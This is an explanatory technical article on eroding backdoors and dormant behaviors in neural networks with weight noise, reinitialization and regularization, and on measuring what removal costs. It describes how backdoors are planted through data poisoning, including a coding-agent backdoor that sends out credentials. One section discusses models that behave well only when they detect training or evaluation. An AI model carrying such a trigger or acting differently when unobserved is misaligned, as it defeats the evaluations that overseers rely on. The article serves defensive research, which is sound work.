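# Removing dormant behaviors from neural networks with weight noise, reinitialization and strong regularization

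## Why a dormant behavior survives ordinary training

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the desired ones. The trained network may still have a dormant behavior, which is one that no input in its current training data activates. The most studied kind is the backdoor, a behavior that someone planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) classifies backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, because the attacker embeds the behavior during training and activates it later by putting the trigger into an input.

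A language model can be trained to answer questions normally unless the prompt contains a trigger string, such as "harbor-seven", that makes it write gibberish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in documents that each joined a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger string and a run of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents supplied 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so the poisoning rate, meaning the share of the training data that carries the trigger, can be tiny.

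The owner of such a model would notice nothing, because ordinary test prompts do not contain the trigger string and clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger) looks fine. Only someone who knows the string can measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. The owner usually does have clean data, meaning trusted examples without the trigger. Erosion means weakening a dormant behavior by changing the weights without using examples of its trigger. The obvious way to attempt it is to train the model further on clean data, but this often works only in part, because of how training determines which weights change.

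### Idle units receive no gradient

A network consists of layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many networks that function is the ReLU, which outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Training also needs a measure of error, the loss L. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps: for every weight w it computes the gradient ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and then applies

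w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A weight with zero gradient stays where it is. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from weights that have already been through training, usually with a smaller learning rate and far less data.

Suppose one unit in the example model detects "harbor-seven". Its output is h = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the output of the previous layer, and a weight v connects it to the part of the network that produces the gibberish. On a prompt without the string, w·x + b is negative and h is zero. The ReLU is flat there, so a small change to w or b leaves h at zero, and the loss has no gradient with respect to either. The gradient for v is proportional to h, so it is also zero. Training on prompts without the string therefore leaves w, b and v unchanged, no matter how many prompts are used.

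Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) gave this explanation in *Fine-Pruning* after reproducing three attacks: a face recognizer triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. In the face and speech networks, they found units that were inactive on clean inputs but active on triggered ones. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack success rate only from 99% to 92% for traffic signs and from 77% to 44% for spoken digits. It removed the face backdoor completely, which the explanation does not predict. Presumably some of that backdoor depended on weights that the network also uses for clean faces.

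They removed the units that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tuned the network, which reduced the attack success rate to 2% for spoken digits and 29% for traffic signs. They also suggested that a stronger version, which would take more computation, could add noise to the parameters before fine-tuning. Some amount of noise must erase the backdoor, since enough of it would amount to starting again from random weights, but they left open how much is needed.

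Liu and colleagues worked with image-style networks built on ReLUs. Many language models use smoother functions, so an idle unit may get a small gradient instead of none. But the argument holds almost exactly for a language model's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) points out that the entry for a rare trigger word gets close to zero gradient in fine-tuning, because the word hardly ever appears in the data. A trigger made of common fragments has less protection, because every ordinary use of a word like "harbor" would nudge that word's entry.

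### A low clean loss leaves little to correct

Weights that clean prompts do use may also barely move. The model already answers clean prompts well, so the loss on them is low and the gradients tend to be small. Nor do those gradients have any particular tendency to point against the backdoor. Write L_bd for the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works. Kurita and colleagues give the effect of one fine-tuning step on it as

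ΔL_bd ≈ −η · (∇L_bd · ∇L_clean)

The product in brackets compares the directions of the two gradients. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, so L_bd rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step does not affect the backdoor. If they point in the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, add a further consideration. An attacker trains the model until the trigger works reliably, so they assume that the starting weights sit at a minimum of L_bd. At a minimum ∇L_bd is zero, and the effect in the formula above vanishes. What remains is

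ΔL_bd ≈ ½ dᵀHd

where d is the displacement of the weights from their starting point and H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply L_bd curves in each direction. The damage to the backdoor grows with the square of the distance: half the movement does a quarter of the damage. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate does not move the weights far.

Wei and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with four different backdoors. They fine-tuned on all the clean data they had, so that a failure could not be blamed on too little data. They then measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss (L_bd) along a straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned weights to twice that distance. Up to the fine-tuned weights, the clean loss fell while L_bd stayed low for every backdoor except BadNets, an early attack that uses a fixed image patch. A little further along, L_bd climbed and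 the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, while the clean loss barely rose. So there were nearby weights that did the ordinary task about as well without the backdoor, but fine-tuning on the clean loss alone stopped before reaching them. *PBP* (2024) reports that clean fine-tuning of malware classifiers also often converges back to the backdoored function, which is why its method perturbs the weights first.

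### Shared weights weaken the argument

This argument assumes that a backdoor has its own weights, which is doubtful because networks use the same weights for many purposes, and training on one thing can disturb another. Liu and colleagues deliberately built a backdoor that shares units with normal behavior. They deleted the idle units, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restored the idle units as decoys, so that clean and triggered inputs excited the same units. Clean fine-tuning worked much better against this backdoor than against the earlier version on traffic signs, cutting the ASR from 90% to 42%, but slightly worse on spoken digits, where it cut the ASR from 78% to 52%.

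Overlap can also arise without such engineering. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size, and found that clean faces now activated the backdoor units too. Deleting idle units and fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 96%. Sharing units ensures that a backdoor's weights receive some gradient, but that gradient does not necessarily point against the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues' product measures whether it does.

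In language models, a dormant behavior seems to share only some of its components with ordinary behavior. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training. One sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. They ranked the attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, by their effect on the triggered switch and again by their effect on the ordinary choice of language. The two top tens had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and the language.

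Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger's signal through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Detectors for ordinary French did not pick up the signal in much of the middle and later layers, but destroying it there stopped the model from switching languages. The signal joined the processing of ordinary language at the last layer, where one component accounted for about 63% of the effect. If other backdoors work like this, training on clean text probably disturbs them mostly near the output. Neither team tested this by training the models further.

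In experiments that do train the model further, the backdoor weakens considerably. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models so that a certain code comment made the model send a file of credentials to an outside server. After 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on clean tasks, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks, then changed those rates by at most one percentage point. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) also found in the Sleeper Agents experiments that planted triggers still worked after safety training. Ordinary training may leave a backdoor that works only some of the time, but that is enough for an attacker who can place the trigger repeatedly.

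Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor more when the data changes and the steps are larger. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fine-tuned small image classifiers on clean images whose angle or color shifted a little each time. The backdoors faded over successive updates, and faster when the shift was larger or the learning rate higher. When the learning rate rose to a high peak and then fell, most backdoors were gone after one update, and accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting level. However, their proof that clean fine-tuning eventually removes a backdoor assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have. Their updates also included weight decay, so the gradient from clean data may not explain the whole effect.

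### Four ways to move the weights anyway

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves many weights close to their starting values. Each of the four erosion methods changes the weights in some way that the gradient from clean data does not.

- Weight noise means adding random numbers, usually Gaussian, to the network's parameters, often before a round of clean fine-tuning. It displaces idle weights as readily as busy ones, whatever their gradients.
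- Reinitialization replaces the trained weights in chosen parts of the network with fresh random ones, and clean training then rebuilds those parts. Gradient descent would have started from the old values, whereas here they are gone.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, and the erosion method consists in raising that fraction above its usual value. Clean gradients replenish the weights that ordinary answers need, while idle weights only shrink.
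- Clean fine-tuning with an added penalty uses a regularizer, a term in the training loss that favors some weights or internal features over others; Wei and colleagues, for example, reward distance from the starting weights. The extra term provides a gradient where the clean loss has next to none.

All four methods can damage ordinary abilities along with the dormant behavior. The resulting drop in clean accuracy or benchmark score is the method's capability loss.

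### Dispositions that nobody planted

Interest in these methods comes partly from a worry that a model could develop a dormant behavior without anyone tampering with it. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that reasons about its training objective and performs well on it unless there are clues that training is over. The paper treats this as a special kind of backdoored model, with the clues as its trigger. Models can already pick up on clues of this sort. In September 2026 the news outlet Transformer reported that, in its written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was under evaluation. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model has a hidden disposition, but a disposition that depends on being tested would require that ability.

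The analogy is loose in ways that matter for erosion. Ordinary training would have produced the disposition, so nobody knows the trigger or can compute an ASR. Most of the evidence on erosion therefore comes from planted backdoors, where the experimenter can measure it. The disposition may also be in use throughout training. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes a system that monitors whether it is in training. A version of the example model could have no secret string and instead check every prompt for signs of training, answering properly whenever it finds them. The units that do the checking would be active on every training prompt and receive gradient like any others, so the argument from idle units does not cover them. It may still cover whatever produces the bad behavior when the signs are absent. The argument from low loss applies to both the checking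 and the bad behavior, because the checking yields correct answers during training and leaves nothing in the clean loss to correct.

ARC doubts that regularization would carry over from backdoors to this case, because many regularizers might favor the disposition, for instance if reasoning toward goals is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. The remark about noise in *Fine-Pruning* has a related problem. Unlimited noise removes a planted backdoor because retraining from random weights on clean data cannot restore the trigger. But if ordinary training produced the disposition, retraining could well produce it again.

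## Measuring what was removed and what it cost

A backdoor's low attack success rate (ASR) means little without a measure of how much capability the model lost. Setting every weight in the network to zero brings the ASR to zero, but the model then gives no useful answer to any prompt. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of the Sleeper Agents experiments, counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stays about as useful on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (following exact instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems).

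Every erosion method has a setting for its strength, such as the amount of noise or the weight of a penalty, and a stronger setting usually lowers both the ASR and the performance. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defenses, reports this tradeoff in image classifiers for neural attention distillation, a defense that fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal features. Clean accuracy fell severely when the matching term had a large weight, but with a small weight the defense could not reduce the ASR of a backdoor called Blended.

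Experimenters who choose a method's strength after seeing the results can make it look good at either removing the planted behavior or preserving ordinary abilities. It is safer to decide before changing any weights how to count the planted behavior, which ordinary abilities to test, which model to compare against, and how much loss of ability is acceptable.

### What to compare against

An ASR measured after a repair can only be interpreted alongside the ASR before it. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested several repairs on image classifiers with six different backdoors. One of the backdoors, WaNet, warps the image slightly, and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) it worked on only 29% of images before any repair. Neural attention distillation did almost nothing, leaving the ASR at 28%, though that would be a decent result for a backdoor that started at 100%.

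A model may classify some triggered images as the attacker's target class for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If the trigger is meant to make the model classify every image as an airplane, a correctly classified photograph of an airplane is not evidence that the backdoor works, so Lukas and Kerschbaum subtract the share of test images that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) goes further and runs the same triggered images through a clean model, then measures the backdoor's effect as the difference in how often the two models predict the target class. The owner of a suspect model rarely has a clean version for comparison, but an experimenter can train one.

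Tests of ordinary abilities need as much care. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined existing model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies on them. Most kept their MMLU scores, but they followed instructions considerably worse than the models they came from and predicted ordinary web text less well. A removal method could do the same kind of damage, and someone who ran only MMLU would miss it. The "before" model in a removal experiment may also be damaged already. Further training can then repair some of that damage, so the model can end up with more than 100% of its earlier score.

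Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, took an unusually full set of measurements on language models. Besides the ASR they recorded:

- the accidental trigger rate, which is how often the planted response appears without the trigger;
- the average relative loss on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following, plus coding where the backdoor concerned code;
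- the change in how often the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request;
- the KL divergence on clean prompts, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved.

Their own method edits the weights using a known trigger, so it is not erosion, but they compared it with methods that don't need the trigger. One of these, CROW, fine-tunes on clean data with an added penalty. CROW cut the average ASR over six backdoors from 99.5% to 5% on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the second-best result of the five methods. It also reduced the model's benchmark performance by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points.

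Averages over several backdoors can also mislead. In the same experiments, plain fine-tuning on clean data left a mean ASR of 69%, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Because ASR must lie between 0% and 100%, a spread that wide means that fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost entirely and barely affected others, so the mean describes none of them well.

### The trade-off curve and its diagonal

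A graph can show retained performance R on the horizontal axis and remaining backdoor behavior B on the vertical axis. R is the model's test score after treatment divided by its score before, and B is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behavior still appears. If the trigger always worked, the untreated model is at R = 1, B = 1. A model with all its weights at zero is at R = 0, B = 0, and the ideal repair is at R = 1, B = 0. Each treatment strength or saved checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through training) adds a point, and the best points form the trade-off curve.

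The diagonal B = R is the trivial baseline. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, which plots such curves for 15 backdoors in a language model, gives the reason. Suppose that for each prompt the owner tosses a biased coin. With probability p the untreated model answers, and otherwise a useless model returns a blank. Then

R = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p
B = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

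The owner can reach any point on the diagonal by choosing p, without changing the original model's weights. A method improves on this only if it gets below the diagonal, where it damages the backdoor more than the model's ordinary abilities.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the model from the previous section that writes gibberish after "harbor-seven" answers 80% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. Its owner tries two amounts of weight noise.

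| Model | Test score | Retained performance R | Remaining ASR | ASR on the diagonal at the same R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Light noise | 72% | 0.90 | 60% | 90% |
| Heavy noise | 20% | 0.25 | 20% | 25% |
| All weights zero | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

Light noise is 30 points below the diagonal and heavy noise is only 5 points below it, although heavy noise looks better by ASR alone because it removed 80% of the backdoor and light noise removed 40%. Combining light noise with the coin can even give a lower ASR than heavy noise at the same test score. If the lightly noised model answers 28% of prompts and the rest get a blank, the test score is about 20%, as with heavy noise, and the ASR is about 17%.

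The owner can also choose at random between any two models, and so reach every point on the straight line that joins them. The curve is therefore the lowest set of straight lines through the measured points that bends only one way (the convex hull). Here it runs from the zero model to light noise to the untreated model, and it excludes heavy noise, which lies above the line. An experimenter can compare methods by the area under the curve, which is 0.35 in this example and 0.5 for the diagonal.

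The argument holds only if a useless model scores zero on the test. Guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If the untreated model scored 75%, a treated model that guessed at random would have R = 0.33 and B = 0, which is well below the diagonal and would look like a successful repair. Math-500 mostly avoids this problem because few guesses at a mathematical answer are right. For multiple-choice tests and image classifiers, subtracting the chance score from the treated and untreated models' scores before dividing corrects for guessing.

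*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* also describes two ways in which such a curve can be too optimistic. One is that the lowest of many checkpoints probably got a favorable sample, since a measured ASR near 50% has a standard error of 5 points with 100 triggered prompts. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts would correct for this.

The other, more serious problem is that whoever draws the curve picks checkpoints by their ASR, and an owner who does not know the trigger cannot do that. This matters because the ASR is noisy during training, and in some runs it falls to zero and later comes back. If it fell steadily, the owner could do about as well by training for as long as the budget allowed. The curve therefore shows the best result that someone with the trigger could get, and an owner without it should expect worse.

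The settings in published results are often chosen using the attack success rate (ASR), which can't be measured without the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) presents a defense for image classifiers with a strength setting β. Raising β lowers both clean accuracy and ASR. The paper uses β = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where it balances the two well, and β = 2.0 on a traffic-sign dataset, because lower settings did not reduce the ASR enough. An owner with a suspect traffic-sign model and no trigger could not have known that 0.5 was too weak.

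### A fixed budget for lost accuracy

A simpler approach is to fix the acceptable loss in advance. Lukas and Kerschbaum allow clean accuracy to drop by at most 2 percentage points. They run each repair, record the accuracy and the ASR every 50 training steps on CIFAR-10 (every 200 on the larger ImageNet), and stop once accuracy falls below the limit. They report the lowest ASR reached within the limit and call the model repaired if that is 5% or less. They knew of no earlier paper on backdoor defenses that stated its maximum acceptable loss.

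A budget is stricter than the combined scores that some papers report. The paper on reconstructing trigger-activated changes uses a score called DER, whose values match this formula:

DER = ½ · (1 + drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy)

Before treatment, its CIFAR-10 classifier with the BadNets patch had a clean accuracy of 93.81% and an ASR of 100%. The defense then ran with three amounts of clean data:

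| Clean data | Accuracy lost | Remaining ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.26 points | 3.53% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 1.78 points | 10.88% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 1.24 points | 14.18% | 92.3% |

None of these models counts as repaired under Lukas and Kerschbaum's rule, although all three scores look excellent. With 1% of clean data, the defense lost more accuracy than the rule allows, and with more data it left the ASR above 5%. A different β might have met both limits. The formula also gives a higher score to a ruined classifier that always outputs one harmless class, with 10% accuracy, than to a model left unchanged (about 58% versus 50%).

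The limit on accuracy loss is arbitrary, and it affects the result a lot. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses the same 2-point limit and reports that ASR falls roughly linearly as the defender accepts more accuracy loss. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows 5%, so its figures are not comparable with results under the tighter limit. A loss in points also differs from a loss relative to the starting accuracy. Two points are 2.1% of the accuracy of a classifier at 95%, but 2.9% for one at 70%, about where Lukas and Kerschbaum's ImageNet models start.

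A budget also doesn't show what a larger loss would achieve. When Lukas and Kerschbaum tried their repair on CLIP, a much larger model that links images to text, most backdoors survived when the loss was limited to 2 points. Many of them could be fully repaired, but with losses of up to 8 points. The budget counts these as failures, whereas a curve would show how much loss each repair required. CROW's result on the Gemma model is similar. It retained about 85% of the benchmark performance with an ASR of 5%. This is far below the diagonal, so the method clearly weakened the backdoors more than the model's abilities, but few owners would accept the loss. A budget is probably more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, while a curve is better for studying how a method works.

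### Choosing settings without knowing the trigger

That leaves the owner's problem of setting the strength without being able to measure the ASR. Lukas and Kerschbaum's answer is to plant a second backdoor, one whose trigger the owner knows:

1. Copy the suspect model. Put a known trigger, in their case the BadNets patch, on some of the trusted images, and train the copy to respond to it.
2. Run the removal method on the copy with every combination of settings from a chosen grid, and measure the clean accuracy and the ASR of the planted trigger each time.
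3. Keep the settings that give the lowest ASR within the accuracy budget.
4. Apply those settings to the original model.

They repeated the search for every dataset, network type and amount of clean data, since the best settings might differ. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure to tune a detector of backdoors in language models. It makes several copies with the planted trigger "nb cf" and several fine-tuned only on clean data, then picks the setting that catches the most planted triggers while raising a false alarm on fewer than 10% of the models.

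The procedure assumes that the settings that remove the planted backdoor also remove the unknown one. The owner can use clean data to measure the original model's accuracy after treatment, but cannot verify that the unknown backdoor is gone.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's results suggest that this trust is only partly justified. They tuned the settings for fine-tuning with weight decay on the BadNets patch, using clean data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. This cut the BadNets backdoor's success rate from 100% to 13%. The same settings left a blended trigger at 45% and an adversarially optimized one at 64%, although both had started slightly lower than BadNets. With 5% of the data, the gap nearly closed, with BadNets and the blended trigger at 9% and the optimized one at 13%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the gap at 1% is large.

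The accuracy lost in repair also depends on how thoroughly the owner plants the backdoor. When Lukas and Kerschbaum used their own repair method on BadNets, repairing a model poisoned with 10 images lowered its accuracy by about 1 point, and repairing one poisoned with 2,000 lowered it by nearly 2. An owner who practices on a weak backdoor may choose settings that are too mild for the real one.

The same trigger can behave differently depending on how it got into the model, as with the sunglasses backdoor that Veldanda and Garg retrained. In the replication of Sleeper Agents, whether clean training removed a backdoor depended on the base model, the optimizer used to plant it, and how the experimenters produced the training answers.

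*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for interpretability tools, which are meant to read a planted behavior from a model's internal activity. How well the tools worked depended strongly and unpredictably on training choices, even among models that showed the behavior equally often. Behaviors mixed into the original post-training were fairly often harder to read than behaviors added afterwards. This is only indirect evidence about removal, but it is relevant because the owner always adds the practice backdoor late, while the real one may have been planted earlier.

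A sensible precaution is to plant several backdoors that differ in trigger, strength and training procedure, and to choose settings that remove even the most persistent one. This is much less useful against a disposition that nobody planted, because a practice backdoor triggered by a fixed patch or string may have very little in common with it.

### When a low attack success rate is wrong

All of this assumes that the attack success rate (ASR) measures the right behavior. In language models it often counts only one exact phrase, and a model can stop producing that phrase without returning to its normal behavior.

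A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong showed how large the error can be. Its author trained two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", then repeated two published repairs. One switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the planted answer. The other computes a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity typical of triggered prompts, and subtracts it at one layer. By the usual count, subtracting the steering vector removed 95% of the backdoor from Llama and 75% from Qwen.

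Many of the remaining answers were still refusals in slightly different words. At the layer where Llama's attack success rate (ASR) was lowest, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." These answers did not count as successful attacks because the wording did not match exactly.

The author therefore had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked it by hand on 280 answers, where it was right about 95% of the time. The new measure, the behavioral attack success rate (BASR), is

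BASR = 1 − G_after / G_expected

where G_after is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair, and G_expected is the share of good answers the model should give if the trigger had no effect. For Llama these were 30.5% and 65.6%, so the BASR was 1 − 0.305/0.656, or about 54%. It had started at 100%, so the repair had removed 46% of the backdoor's effect instead of 95%. For Qwen the removal fell from 75% to 28%.

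The choice of measure also changed which repair looked best. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama looked better by attack success rate (ASR), but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

Both repairs use triggered examples to find what to change, so these percentages do not predict how well an erosion method would work. But the same counting error could just as easily affect erosion. Noise that slightly garbles a memorized refusal would lower the ASR but still leave the user without an answer. Similarly, an image classifier might stop labeling a triggered stop sign as the attacker's chosen class but still misclassify it. Measuring accuracy on triggered images against their correct labels catches this.

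The BASR also cannot distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage. A model that answers every prompt badly gets a BASR of 100%, even if the trigger no longer makes any difference. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to score the treated model on the same prompts with and without the trigger. The LessWrong author also scored prompts without the trigger, and found that switching off attention heads made both models refuse some harmless requests. These refusals began no later than the first improvement on triggered prompts, so for these two models, switching off heads never gave the benefit without the harm, whatever the number of heads.

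## Adding random noise to the weights

Weight noise is the simplest of the four erosion methods, and the owner needs clean data only to measure the damage. *Fine-Pruning* left open how much noise it takes to erase a backdoor. Because the noise is added to all weights alike, the amount depends mostly on how strongly the network computes the planted response compared with its ordinary ones.

### The procedure

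The owner keeps a copy of the original weights and then works through these steps:

1. Measure the original model on clean tests and fix the largest acceptable loss.
2. Choose a noise scale σ. For every weight w, draw a number ε from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replace w with w + σε.
3. Run the same tests on the noisy model. In an experiment with a known trigger, measure the attack success rate (ASR) too.
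4. Restore the original weights and repeat with a new draw (a new "seed"), several times at each scale, over scales that run from almost harmless to ruinous.
5. Keep the largest scale that stays within the limit, and decide whether to fine-tune the noisy model on clean data. If fine-tuning follows, the limit should apply to the fine-tuned model, since training can repair much of the damage.

Restoring the weights in step 4 prevents noise from accumulating across draws. Without this step, ten independent draws at scale σ would amount to a single draw at about 3.2σ.

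A single σ for the whole network is easy to set, but it treats layers unequally. Noise of 0.01 is half the size of the weights in a layer where they are typically 0.02, and a tenth of their size in a layer where they are typically 0.1. The alternative is to set the noise for each layer l in proportion to its own weights:

σ_l = α · std(W_l)

With α = 0.1, noise changes the weights of every layer by about 10%. Neither choice is clearly better for weakening the dormant behavior, because the owner doesn't know which layers produce it.

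The noise is drawn once and stays fixed across prompts, so the network remains as deterministic as before. One draw may damage an ability that another leaves intact, so results from a single seed are weak evidence of the method's typical effect. The average over seeds estimates what an owner would get from one draw. The best seed shows what a search over seeds could find, but its score is biased upward, like the score of the best of many checkpoints.

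### What noise does to one layer

Take a linear layer that turns an input x into m outputs, y = Wx. Adding a matrix E of independent noise gives

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

Each entry of the noise vector Ex is a sum of random terms and has standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. Ex has m entries, so its length is about σ√m · ‖x‖.

Now suppose that planting the backdoor added a term s·uvᵀ to W. Here v is the direction in which the trigger moves the layer's input, u is the direction of the planted response, both have length 1, and s is the strength of the response. An input along v then produces a planted response of length s‖x‖. The noise is equally long when

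σ = s / √m

In an invented example, the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, its weights are typically about 0.02, and s = 2. The noise then matches the planted response at σ = 2/√4,096, or about 0.031, which is larger than a typical weight.

The layer's ordinary output has usually suffered badly by then. If the ordinary weights behave roughly like independent random numbers, a clean input produces an output about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 times its own length. The noise compares with the two signals as follows:

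| Noise scale σ | Length of noise, as a multiple of ‖x‖ | Share of ordinary output | Share of planted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.32 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.010 | 0.64 | 50% | 32% |
| 0.020 | 1.28 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.031 | 2.00 | 156% | 100% |

If u and v are spread evenly over the outputs and inputs, the planted term changes each weight by only about 2/4,096, or 0.0005. These changes add together to produce one response, while random changes mostly cancel, so the noise has to be 64 times as large per weight to have the same effect.

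Real thresholds could be higher than this because a later unit that reads only the direction u receives noise of σ‖x‖ instead of σ√m · ‖x‖. Even at σ = 0.031, the planted response would be 64 times as large as that noise. Thresholds could also be lower, because every layer adds its own noise and many networks rescale each layer's output to a fixed length, which shrinks the planted response once noise makes up much of the total.

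The order in which noise destroys behaviors is more predictable than the exact amount of noise needed to destroy each one. Noise removes weak computations first, whether or not they are dormant. A weak backdoor may vanish before the model loses much, but a strong one can outlast skills the owner uses every day. Training a backdoor until its trigger works nearly every time probably makes it strong.

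For small noise, a similar calculation covers the whole network. The noise pushes each weight up as often as down, so the gradient's contribution averages to zero, and the expected rise in a loss L is

E[ΔL] ≈ ½σ² · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, adds up the curvature of L over all the weights. The formula applies to the clean loss and to the backdoor loss L_bd, each with its own Hessian. Mild noise therefore hurts the backdoor more only if L_bd has the larger total curvature. Wei and colleagues did find nearby weights where the backdoor was gone and the clean loss had barely risen. But random noise spreads its movement over millions of directions, and hardly any of it goes toward such a place. Some fine-tuning methods compute a worst-case perturbation at every step instead, which acts as an added penalty.

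### Noise alone on backdoored image classifiers

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, measured weight noise as a baseline for their own repair method. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house-number digits), and two common image classifier designs, VGG and ResNet. They trained two backdoored networks for each combination of dataset and design. To plant the backdoor, they put a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images and relabeled those images as class 1.

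They then added Gaussian noise to each network, with no fine-tuning afterwards, and averaged the results over 50 draws. As the standard deviation of the noise they took the absolute difference between the two networks, presumably weight by weight. Before the noise, the two VGG networks on CIFAR-10 had clean accuracies of 85% and 87% and attack success rates of 99.9% and 98%. The two ResNets on SVHN had accuracies of about 95% and 92%, and their triggers worked on 99.8% of images. The noisy networks scored as follows:

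| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy with noise (two networks) | ASR with noise (two networks) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 21%, 24% | 97%, 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12%, 10% | 95%, 97% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 13%, 11% | 51%, 42% |
| SVHN, VGG | 22%, 16% | 79%, 62% |

Both datasets have ten classes, and guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. After correcting for chance, the first VGG network retained (21 − 10)/(85 − 10), or about 15%, of its performance and 97% of its backdoor, which puts it far above the diagonal on the trade-off graph. The owner would have done much better by discarding 85% of the unmodified network's answers at random, which would have kept about 15% of both. On SVHN, the noise roughly halved the ResNets' ASR, but those networks could no longer recognize digits.

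Some of these ASRs may not reflect a working trigger. The second CIFAR-10 ResNet had a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 97%, about what a network would score if it put nearly every image in class 1, with or without the white block. The noise fails as a repair either way, but measuring how often the noisy network assigns clean images to class 1 would show whether the backdoor survived or the network collapsed onto the attacker's class.

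An average over 50 draws could hide a single successful one, so Zhao and colleagues also made 1,000 noisy copies of one backdoored network, again using the difference between the two networks as the noise scale. The copies had low clean accuracy and high ASR, and the researchers concluded that finding a good model this way is "unlikely, if not impossible". The single-layer calculation supports this. At σ = 0.031, the noise along the planted direction has a standard deviation of 0.031 for an input of length 1, so cancelling a response of 2 would take a draw 64 standard deviations from the mean, which is too unlikely to expect even in a billion attempts.

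These experiments tested only one noise scale, a very large one. Two networks trained separately usually have largely unrelated weights, so the difference between them is about as large as the weights themselves. Milder noise would have reduced accuracy less, and a sweep over scales would show whether results at any scale fall below the diagonal. The calculation gives little reason to expect that for backdoors as reliable as these, but it does not replace the measurement.

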